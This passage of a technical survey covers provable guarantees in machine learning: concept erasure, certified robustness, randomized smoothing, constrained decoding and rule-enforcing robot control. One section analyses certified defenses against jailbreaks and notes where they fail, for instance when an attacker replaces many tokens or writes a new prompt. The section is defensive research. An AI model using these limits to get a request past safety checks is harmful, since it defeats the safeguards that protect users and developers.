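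The guarantee therefore concerns the concepts that people want to keep. Zhang and colleagues say erasure should mean that no prompt for the unwanted object ever produces a picture of it, but they don't prove that their method achieves this. They prove that, under some conditions, the concept's output changes by at least a certain amount, but a large change in one layer doesn't rule out the unwanted object, such as a golf ball, appearing in the finished picture.

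The test results are nevertheless very good. Across ten objects, a separate classifier recognized the requested object in 85.9% of pictures before the edit and 0.8% afterwards. With an older method that fine-tunes the generator, the figure was 7.2%. Fine-tuning also lowered recognition of other objects by 19.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the exact formula.

The loss of 2.4 points shows that even the proved half of the method doesn't fully hold in the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion adds information about each word's position to that word's vector, so the edited layer never receives the exact vectors used in the proof. Other layers then mix the words together. When Zhang and colleagues edited a newer generator, FLUX, they changed an earlier layer, before the position information is added, and the loss fell to 0.6 points.

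## What does a guarantee cost in accuracy? Evidence from certified robustness

Erasing linearly readable gender information with LEACE lowered a profession classifier's accuracy by two percentage points. Making an image classifier's answers provably stable usually lowers accuracy much more. Researchers have measured this loss for years on the same few image datasets, so it's unusually well documented.

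The proofs address adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a very common version, the attacker can change every color value in an image by up to a fixed amount. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each one change by up to 8, which people barely notice. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters the classifier's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows the answer is stable but not that it is correct, so even a classifier that always answers "seven" would have a certificate for every image.

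### Intervals and triangles

Most networks in this research alternate weighted sums with ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To prove that an answer is stable, a verifier has to bound the network's output over all allowed inputs. The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer.

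The triangle relaxation is tighter. Suppose a ReLU's input v lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The ReLU's graph over that range is a bent line, and the relaxation allows every point in the smallest triangle that contains it. The output is then at least 0, at least v, and at most u(v − l)/(u − l).

A network with a single ReLU shows the difference. It computes the larger of two numbers:

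max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. Interval analysis bounds x − y between −1 and 1, and so bounds the ReLU's output between 0 and 1. Adding y gives a range from 0 to 2. As in Omohundro's x − x example, interval analysis treats the two terms as independent, although both contain y.

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the triangle relaxation limits ReLU(x − y) to at most (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 when x and y are both 1. At that point the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.5.

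If the safety property is that the output stays below 1.2, the network is safe, but a verifier using either method has to return "unknown". A verifier can find the true maximum of 1 by handling two cases separately, since the output is x when x is at least y and y otherwise. Branch-and-bound verifiers do this systematically by computing quick bounds, splitting a ReLU into its two cases if the bounds are too loose, and repeating. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU that might switch, so 50 such ReLUs could mean about 10^15 cases.

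### What no ReLU network can do

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs.

A finite network has finitely many ReLUs, so some point on the line x = y has a small region around it where each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. In that region, Baader and colleagues can replace the network with a single-ReLU network without making the triangle bounds looser. The replacement has to be y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound is too high.

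This is surprising because the true range is trivial to find. The function never falls when x or y rises, so its largest value is always at the corner of the box where both are largest.

Functions of one variable are easier. Triangle bounds can be exact for any convex function made of finitely many straight pieces, and interval bounds can be exact if such a function only rises or only falls. Interval bounds fail once the function has to switch between rising and falling. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this with three points on a line, where the middle one has a different label from the other two. ReLU networks can classify every input correctly up to the midpoints between the points, but interval analysis can't prove that any of these networks does so.

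Bounding several ReLUs together can make the bounds for max(x, y) exact. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the error of these multi-neuron relaxations can be arbitrarily large, even when they bound all the ReLUs in a layer together.

In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the first part of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). A convex set that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them, so any convex relaxation must allow (1, 1). The rest of the network takes a pair (a, b) and computes |a − 1| + |b − 1|. This is at least 1 for every pair that can occur, but it's 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation's lower bound is too low by at least 1. Mao and colleagues show two ways around the barrier. A developer can add ReLUs that leave the function unchanged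 but make it easier to bound, or a verifier can split the inputs into smaller regions.

### How intervals can still come close

An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues also describe, seems to contradict all this. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error ε above 0, there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds are within ε of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

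Both results are true because the impossibility theorems are about exact bounds. Similarly, finite decimals can get arbitrarily close to 1/3 without ever equaling it.

For max(x, y), such a network is easy to build. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal steps, and let s_k(x) = min(1, ReLU(nx − k)), which measures how much of step k the number x has covered. The network computes

(1/n) × the sum of min(1, s_k(x) + s_k(y)) for k = 0, 1, ..., n − 1

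This adds up the steps that at least one of the two numbers has covered, and the result is always within 1/(2n) of max(x, y). Neither the sum nor any s_k decreases when x or y increases. Interval analysis therefore finds the network's exact range, giving an upper bound of 1 instead of 2 on the unit square. With n = 50, the network's output is within 0.01 of max(x, y), but the network needs 250 ReLUs instead of one.

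So the theorems don't establish any minimum loss of accuracy. They suggest why a network of fixed size might lose some, since it must use part of its capacity to be easy to bound. Mirman and colleagues consider their theorem an explanation for the accuracy gap seen in practice. The theorem may be part of the explanation, but it requires proofs right up to the boundary between labels, while image tests require only stability within a small distance.

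### Training on attacks and training on bounds

In adversarial training, a program attacks the network during training by searching for a harmful change to each image, and the network then learns from the altered images. The search may miss the worst change. Certified training instead uses a loss computed from bounds that cover every allowed change. For any image,

loss on the attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

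Adversarial training reduces the loss on the perturbations an attack finds. This is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. Certified training reduces a provable upper bound instead, which pushes the network toward functions whose bounds are tight.

Interval bounds have produced the best results in practice, even though they're the loosest. Tighter bounds ought to work better because they rule out fewer good networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of interval bounds to their relative smoothness. With tighter relaxations, a small change to the weights can make the loss jump, and training then goes badly. Baader and colleagues suspect that tighter relaxations would produce better networks if someone solved this problem.

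The best recent methods mix the two losses, for example as (1 − α) × attack loss + α × bound loss, with α between 0 and 1. The mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't weaken the final proof, because a branch-and-bound verifier checks the finished network separately.

### The same network with and without a proof

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare two seven-layer networks of the same design, trained on the same data with the same limit on changes to the input. They train the first adversarially and the second to imitate the first one's answers while keeping its own interval bounds tight.

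| Images and allowed change | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.3 of the brightness range | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| | Certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Small photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
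| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Small photos, 200 classes (TinyImageNet), 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | Certified | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For digits, the guarantee barely reduces accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network is nearly 20 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network on ordinary images and about 5 points less accurate under attack. A developer who cared only about resisting known attacks would choose the adversarially trained network.

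The zero results need careful interpretation. Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none. De Palma tried 500 images with similar adversarially trained networks and verified none for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 1.2% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 17.4% for TinyImageNet. A failed verification doesn't mean that the image is vulnerable. The true share of stable, correct answers lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the adversarially trained network at 8/255, that range is about 0 to 42%.

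### Where the lost accuracy goes

Part of the accuracy loss comes from training for robustness, even without a proof. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, report that the same seven-layer design reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowers this to between 74% and 79%, depending on the method, and certified training lowers it to 54%. Robustness without a proof therefore accounts for a third to a half of the total loss. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds a similar drop on the harder CIFAR-100, where adversarial training at 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by about 17 points compared with models of the same design.

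Loose bounds in the final verification account for very little of the lost accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network's accuracy under attack is only 0.85 points above its certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add at most that much. At 2/255, the difference is 3.3 points. Loose bounds reduce accuracy mostly during training, which has to produce a network on which the bounds happen to be tight.

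Better optimization has helped, but unevenly. In earlier work, *CTBENCH* fixed faulty implementations and tuned older methods properly, and much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappeared. Since then, progress has depended heavily on the size of the allowed change. At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen from 56% with plain interval training to 65% with the method of Melis and colleagues. At 8/255, it has risen from 35.28% to 35.84%, although ordinary accuracy rose by 5 points.

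That near-standstill makes De Palma suspect that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at larger changes. Nobody has proved this, but a different design does better. SortNet belongs to a family of networks that limit their own sensitivity. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When someone knows L, one run of the network is enough for a certificate. For Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, the answer is stable within

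(top score − runner-up's score) / (L√2)

With scores of 3 and 2 and L = 1, that distance is about 0.71. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an easy upper bound on L, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the bound is 1,024 and the certified distance shrinks to almost nothing. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, which restricts the functions the network can compute.

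On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% ordinary accuracy, both higher than the certified ReLU network in the table. So at least 4.5 points of the ReLU network's shortfall come from its design or training rather than from certification itself. But SortNet is about 8 points worse at 2/255 and 10 points worse on TinyImageNet, so it isn't a general solution.

The gap looks much larger when adversarial training is scaled up. With an enormous amount of computation, it has reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. No one knows how much of the gap between 40% and 74% certified training could close with the same resources. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the loss of expressive power during training rather than from loose verification, which faster verifiers could fix.

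### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this restriction on the network. It takes any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an image, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the answer can't change if the image moves by less than a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

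Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each color value, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is about 0.64. An attacker could move an image about that far by changing one color value by 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by 16 steps each.

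In the proof, the worst classifier that would give these probabilities divides the space of images with a flat boundary, perpendicular to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance t, the probability of the original answer falls to Φ(1.28 − t/0.5) in the worst case, where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. This probability is still 75% at t = 0.3 but reaches 50% at t = 0.64, so the answer could change. Because such a classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

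The guarantee is partly statistical, since no one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. If the classifier gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.4 with the same noise. Doubling that radius would take more than 150 million copies, all with the same answer.

More noise also allows a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a set of full-size photos in 1,000 classes, on which no other certified method worked at the time. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier had 49% certified accuracy and 67% ordinary accuracy. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

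Later work has improved these results moderately. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with sensitivity limits. It reports 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and 24.8% at a radius of 2, compared with 19% at that radius in 2019. The comparison is rough, because the paper's figures for plain smoothing are far below those Cohen and colleagues published.

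### Why larger images are harder

A Euclidean certificate of radius R also implies a limit on changes to every color value at once. If an attacker changes each of d values by an amount e, the image moves by e√d, so the answer is stable as long as e is below R/√d. With a radius of 0.64, the limit is about 3/255 per value for a 32-by-32 color image, which has 3,072 values, but only about 0.4/255 for a 224-by-224 image, which has 150,528. Ordinary image files store color values in steps of 1/255, so a limit below 1/255 doesn't cover any file in which every value has been changed.

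Other kinds of noise can't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across color values. They prove that the certified limit per value can't exceed

σ/(2√2 × √d) × [1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B]

With the numbers above, this is about 5/255 for the small image and 0.7/255 for the large one. In this example, changing the shape of the noise could therefore improve on the normal distribution by a factor of less than two.

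Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extend the problem to noise of any kind in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. To certify every possible classifier against changes of up to a fixed size in each value, the noise variance in at least 99% of the values must grow in proportion to d, the number of values in the image. They conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information as images get larger.

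That conclusion seems too pessimistic for photographs, because neighboring pixels tend to be similar. Cohen and colleagues note that people can still recognize high-resolution images under heavier noise. If a classifier averages each 7-by-7 block of a 224-by-224 photo, it gets a 32-by-32 image with one-seventh of the noise. It could then handle σ = 3.5 about as well as it handled 0.5 on the small image. The radius would be seven times larger, and the limit per value would return to about 3/255. But the classifier would lose any detail too fine for a 32-by-32 image, so the guarantee would still reduce its expressive power.

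All these limits apply to proofs that use only the classifier's outputs on noisy images. Interval bounds and Lipschitz constants use the network's internal structure, so the dimension theorems don't apply to them.

### Whether small pixel changes are the right threat

A limit on pixel changes is easy to state precisely, but it leaves out many changes that people would hardly notice. Shifting a photo of a zebra one pixel to the left can change color values along the edges of the stripes by far more than 8 steps, so an 8/255 certificate doesn't cover the shifted photo. Turning the photo slightly or taking it in different light can also exceed the limit.

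Brau and colleagues note that harmful small perturbations are easy to compute but seldom occur by chance. A certificate against such perturbations is therefore mainly useful against a deliberate attacker, and many attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, cover part of it or draw on it.

Small changes matter most when a person and a model both look at the same image. A doctor reading the same X-ray as a classifier would notice a large alteration but not one of 2/255. In that setting the specification gap is fairly narrow, and a certificate could justify losing several points of accuracy. The accuracy loss at 8/255 is harder to justify. The certified network in the table misclassifies 46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos, compared with 26% for the adversarially trained one, and those extra errors affect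 every user even when nobody attacks.

### Certificates for language models

Language models pose extra problems for all these methods. They are mostly transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weight it gives each token depends on the tokens themselves. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for older image networks. Text also has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so the noise Cohen and colleagues used doesn't carry over to words.

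Researchers have instead adapted the idea of voting. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), makes many copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the formal certificate. If each of N copies independently resists the jailbreak with probability a, the chance that the defense holds is the chance that at least half of them resist:

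the sum of C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N − t) for t from N/2, rounded up, to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and a = 0.8, the defense holds 98.8% of the time. With a = 0.4, it holds only 25% of the time, so voting is worse than using a single altered copy.

The certificate therefore depends on a, which is calculated by assuming that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In tests, the success rate of jailbreaks fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the jailbreak fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but it has the same problem as the self-driving car's world model, because ε comes from experiments with known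 attacks and a new attack may behave differently.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses random deletion instead of random characters. Deletion certificates generally rely on giving the model only a few randomly chosen tokens for each vote, so that most votes don't include the tokens an attacker changed. Suppose each vote uses 10 tokens from a 100-token prompt, and the attacker replaces 2. The chance that a vote includes neither is (90/100) × (89/99), or about 81%, so the attacker can influence at most 19% of the votes. If more than 69% of the votes were for refusing, a majority will still be for refusing after the attack.

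This guarantee needs no assumption about how attacks behave, but the model has to judge a request from a tenth of its text. The guarantee also weakens quickly as an attacker replaces more tokens. Replacing 20 of the 100 tokens lets the attacker influence about 90% of the votes, which makes the certificate useless.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general. Its own method needs no access to a model's internals, so a company could use it with a closed model from another developer. But smoothing certificates only limit the effect of edits to a particular prompt, and someone with a dangerous request can write a completely new one.

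## What does restricting the output cost? Evidence from constrained decoding

Certified training lowers an image classifier's accuracy because it has to produce a network whose outputs are easy to bound. Constrained decoding avoids this problem by leaving a language model's weights alone and blocking some of the tokens it could write next. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the network's internals and works for a model of any size. But blocking tokens also changes which of the permitted texts the model writes, and this sometimes makes its answers much worse.

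### How blocking works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software either picks one at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. Constrained decoding adds a grammar, which is a set of formal rules defining which texts are legal, and a parser, which is a program that checks the text so far against those rules. The parser lists every token that could still lead to a legal text. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and then picks a token.

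Suppose a reply must be a record in JSON, a common data format, with one field called "answer" that holds a whole number. The first token must open the record with a brace, so the software blocks tokens such as "The" and "Sure". After the digits 14, the model can add another digit or close the record. It can stop only when the record is complete.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that the parser has to decide whether an unfinished text can still be completed into a valid program. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it judges whole programs.

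*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a short proof that every finished output obeys the grammar, whatever the prompt. Each permitted token leaves a text that can still be completed to obey the grammar, and the model can stop only when the text already does.

The model may never finish, though, because the grammar allows it to keep adding digits to the number forever. The grammar also doesn't check whether 14 is the right answer or whether the advice in a text field is dangerous. If the record must contain a dose in milligrams, the model can't write that no dose is safe unless the developer included that option.

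### Seventeen legal strings

Blocking can badly distort a model's choices among legal texts. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Parser Already Knows* with a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-bit strings that begin with 1. Suppose the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. If we discarded the illegal strings, each of the 17 legal ones would have probability 1/17.

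Under blocking, both bits are legal at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, only 00000 is possible, so the software forces four more zeros. 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, which is 8.5 times too high. Each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32, about half what it should be.

The parser checks whether a legal ending exists but not how likely the model is to reach it. If the model writes freely after a first 0, it has a 1/16 chance of producing four more zeros. After a first 1, every ending is legal. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability p(v) by h(v), the chance that the model would reach a legal ending by writing freely from there:

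corrected probability of v = p(v) × h(v) / (the sum of p × h over all tokens)

For the first bit, p × h is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1. The 16/17 is divided equally among the 16 strings that begin with 1, so every legal string has probability 1/17.

Alpay and Senturk prove that ordinary blocking matches this correction at a given step exactly when h is the same for every legal token. If a model almost always follows the format without blocking, h is close to 1 for nearly every legal token, so blocking barely distorts its token probabilities.

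Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all legal continuations. The example has at most 16, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible ten-token continuations.

### How far blocking moves the model

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how much blocking changes the model's distribution at each step. Let a be the total probability that the model had already given to legal tokens. Rescaling multiplies the probability of every legal token by 1/a, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is

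log(1/a)

If a is 0.9, each legal token becomes 11% more likely and the distortion is about 0.105. If a is 0.01, each becomes 100 times as likely and the distortion is about 4.6. The distortions add up over a text, so one step at 0.01 contributes as much as about 44 steps at 0.9.

In the five-bit example, a is 1 at the first step, so that step adds no distortion. After a first 0, a is 1/2 at each of the four forced steps, which adds 4 × 0.693 = 2.77. Half of the outputs begin with 0, so the average distortion is 1.39. Any method that writes only legal strings must differ from the free model by at least log(32/17), or 0.63, so more than half of the distortion comes from blocking one step at a time.

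The formula doesn't show where the mistake happened. The model becomes too likely to write 00000 when it picks the first bit, where the measured distortion is zero. The distortion appears only at later bits. A large distortion can also be harmless in itself, for example when the software forces an opening brace that the model would rarely have written.

Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and allowed only a JSON record with the final answer. It answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while x is 14. They attribute the error to the forced formatting tokens, which make the model continue a text it would rarely have written and so shift its later predictions. But the format also left the model no room to work out the last step.

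### What a model can't compute without working

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that allowing a model too few tokens can limit what it can compute. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it writes each token. If the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, such as yes and no, the model has to finish within a fixed number of tokens, however long the question is. Under an assumption about the precision of the model's arithmetic, it can then solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve.

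Complexity theorists widely believe that deciding whether someone can drive from A to B on a map of one-way streets is a problem outside TC⁰. If they're right, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for maps of every size when it may write only yes or no. If it can write first, a suitable model could explore the streets one at a time and keep notes. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a grammar of the form "reasoning, then answer" restores this ability. For any polynomial-time algorithm, some fixed-depth model can carry it out in the reasoning part and then give an answer the grammar allows.

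The theorem covers only grammars with finitely many outputs, and the positive result concerns specially built models. The limit also comes from the shortness of the answer rather than from blocking itself, since a model trained to reply with a single word would have the same limit without any blocking. So this loss of expressive power comes from a badly chosen grammar, which the developer can change.

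The CRANE method applies the remedy to existing models. The model writes freely until it produces an agreed opening marker, the grammar then applies until the closing marker, and the model can write freely again. Instructions and examples in the prompt teach the model to use the markers. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on math word problems whose answers are formulas. CRANE was the most accurate method for all nine models they tried, including these three:

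| Model | Constrained throughout | Free, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

In a second test, models translated English into formal logic. Constrained decoding beat unconstrained writing with reasoning on all three models, which fits the theory because the grammar for this task already allowed reasoning inside comments. CRANE did better still. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it scored 46%, compared with 39% for ordinary constrained decoding.

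CRANE's guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the text between the markers, and nothing forces the model to write them. In the math test, between 88% and 100% of CRANE's formulas were valid. Ordinary constrained decoding reached 91% to 99%, so an implementation can also fall short of what the theorem guarantees. In the logic test, only 77% to 88% of the constrained outputs compiled. They averaged between 550 and 776 tokens, and the limit was 800, so many probably reached it before they finished.

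### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues keep the full guarantee by having the model answer twice. The model first writes a draft with no restrictions, then receives the question and the draft and writes the final reply with illegal tokens blocked from the first token onward. The draft makes the legal tokens more likely, so a rises and the distortion falls. Averaged over six models and four tests, the share of replies that were both correct and in the right format rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

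The gain looks less complete next to what the same models can do without blocking. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model size (parameters) | Free | Constrained | Draft, then constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
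| 14 billion | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Drafting recovered between a third and three-quarters of the loss. Reddy and colleagues attribute the trade-off between quality and validity largely to how developers enforce constraints. That may be true of the smallest models, but the largest one still lost 17 points.

They also checked whether the loss came from describing the format in the prompt. The description alone lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and blocking then lowered them by another 9 to 28. This rules out the prompt as the main cause, but it doesn't separate distortion from the loss of free reasoning, since an unblocked model can lay out its working in any form. Drafting both restores that freedom and raises a, so its success doesn't show which of the two caused the loss either.

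Even the name of a field can affect accuracy. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) used JSON records with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le renamed the reasoning field from "steps" to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 89% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 61% to 48%. When Le put the sentence in the prompt as well, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68%. The effects on MATH500 were mostly too small to be sure of. The structure and its guarantee were the same every time, so a developer can't predict the effect on accuracy from the grammar and has to measure it.

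### Estimating the correction

Özgü and colleagues address the bias in the five-bit example by estimating h. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 texts freely, recording the parser's state at every token and whether each finished text is legal. They then train a very small model to predict legality from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, the software multiplies each legal token's probability by this prediction.

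The correction can't break the guarantee, because it never restores a blocked token. If the small model is wrong, the outputs are less natural but still follow the rule. The proof covers compliance with the rule, and the small model, which is learned and has no proof, improves the other qualities of the output.

They tested this on 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. With plain blocking, the average divergence from the ideal distribution was about 0.16. The simplest correction that used the parser's state reduced it to about 0.04 and took 2.5 seconds per output instead of 3.0. An older method, which learns the correction afresh while it generates, took 16.6 seconds and was further from the ideal than plain blocking, at least within the 100 samples the researchers could feasibly draw. On a full grammar for database queries, the older method took about 84 minutes for one output.

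The new correction also helped on three of four database queries, but did worse than plain blocking on the fourth, which combined two tables. All these figures measure how close the output is to what the model would have written by itself, not whether it is correct, so a model that is more likely to write wrong formulas will remain so even after a perfect correction.

### Code that follows the rules

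Blocking can enforce type rules as well as syntax. Mündler and colleagues found that only 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by open-weight models were syntax errors. The other 94% were violations of the language's type rules, such as passing a number to a function that needs text.

Their parser therefore tracks the type of every variable. In one example, the model has begun a call to a function that needs text and has just written the name of a variable that holds a number. The parser searches for operations that convert a number to text. It blocks the comma that would end the argument there, but allows the model to add such a conversion.

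This reduced compilation errors by more than half when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, because a program can have no type errors and still compute the wrong answer. When models repaired programs that hadn't compiled, the number that worked correctly rose by 37%.

Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) prove a stronger guarantee in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. In a video game they built at Netflix, a language model writes scripts for new spells and effects during play, and the game runs them immediately, with no programmer to check them. Every script the method finishes is guaranteed to stop and to run without errors in the game engine.

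Li and colleagues restricted the programming language to get this guarantee. It has no recursive functions or growable lists, and it limits how many times loops can run and how deeply effects can trigger one another. They accept the loss of expressive power because most game scripts are simple. Generation was also slower, at 7.6 tokens per second compared with 18.9 without constraints.

The method failed only when the model didn't finish. Blocking sometimes left the model repeating itself until it reached the limit of 1,500 tokens. The method had the highest success rate of those tested, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model without constraints, produced slightly more scripts of the highest quality when it could correct its errors (38 out of 80, compared with 33). Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged quality, so the comparison may favor its own scripts. Unlike a full program proof, the guarantee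 doesn't cover what a script is supposed to do, so a spell described as healing could still poison the player.

### Limits on what a robot does

Some robots run on models that choose movements from a short list, much as a language model chooses tokens, so software can block movements in the same way it blocks tokens. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) uses rules written in signal temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until" with time limits. One rule requires a household robot to reach its charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 steps, and never enter the bedroom.

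For each possible movement, the software simulates the movement and then the actions of a backup controller built only to satisfy the rule. It blocks the movement if the simulated path breaks the rule. Like a shield that looks several steps ahead, this catches movements that are harmless now but would make it impossible to meet a deadline. An earlier system, SafeDec, predicts only one step ahead, which is enough to enforce "never enter the bedroom" but not "reach the charger in time".

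In a simulated house, the researchers asked the robot to find an alarm clock. Without the rule, it went straight to the bedroom and found one. With the rule, it charged first and then found another clock in the bathroom.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will satisfy the rule if it moves exactly as the simulation predicts and the backup controller can satisfy the rule from the starting point. Text generation doesn't need the first assumption, because adding a token always produces exactly the expected text, while a robot's wheel can slip. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls claims of this kind "narrow but strong", since they hold only for the rule someone wrote down.

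The researchers then tested how the restriction affected performance. They told robots to find a laptop, under an added rule to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two forbidden ones. They ran each setup 200 times.

| Robot model | Found the laptop, no rule enforced | With the first backup controller | With the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
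| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Enforcement raised the share of runs that satisfied the rule from zero to 100% for every robot. The proof guarantees the 100% when the simulated robot moves exactly as predicted. The loss from enforcing the same rule ranged from 1 to 22.5 points. SPOC learned by imitating expert routes, and such models tend to struggle when something pushes them off those routes. The second backup controller probably rescued the robot from fewer situations, so the software had to block more movements.

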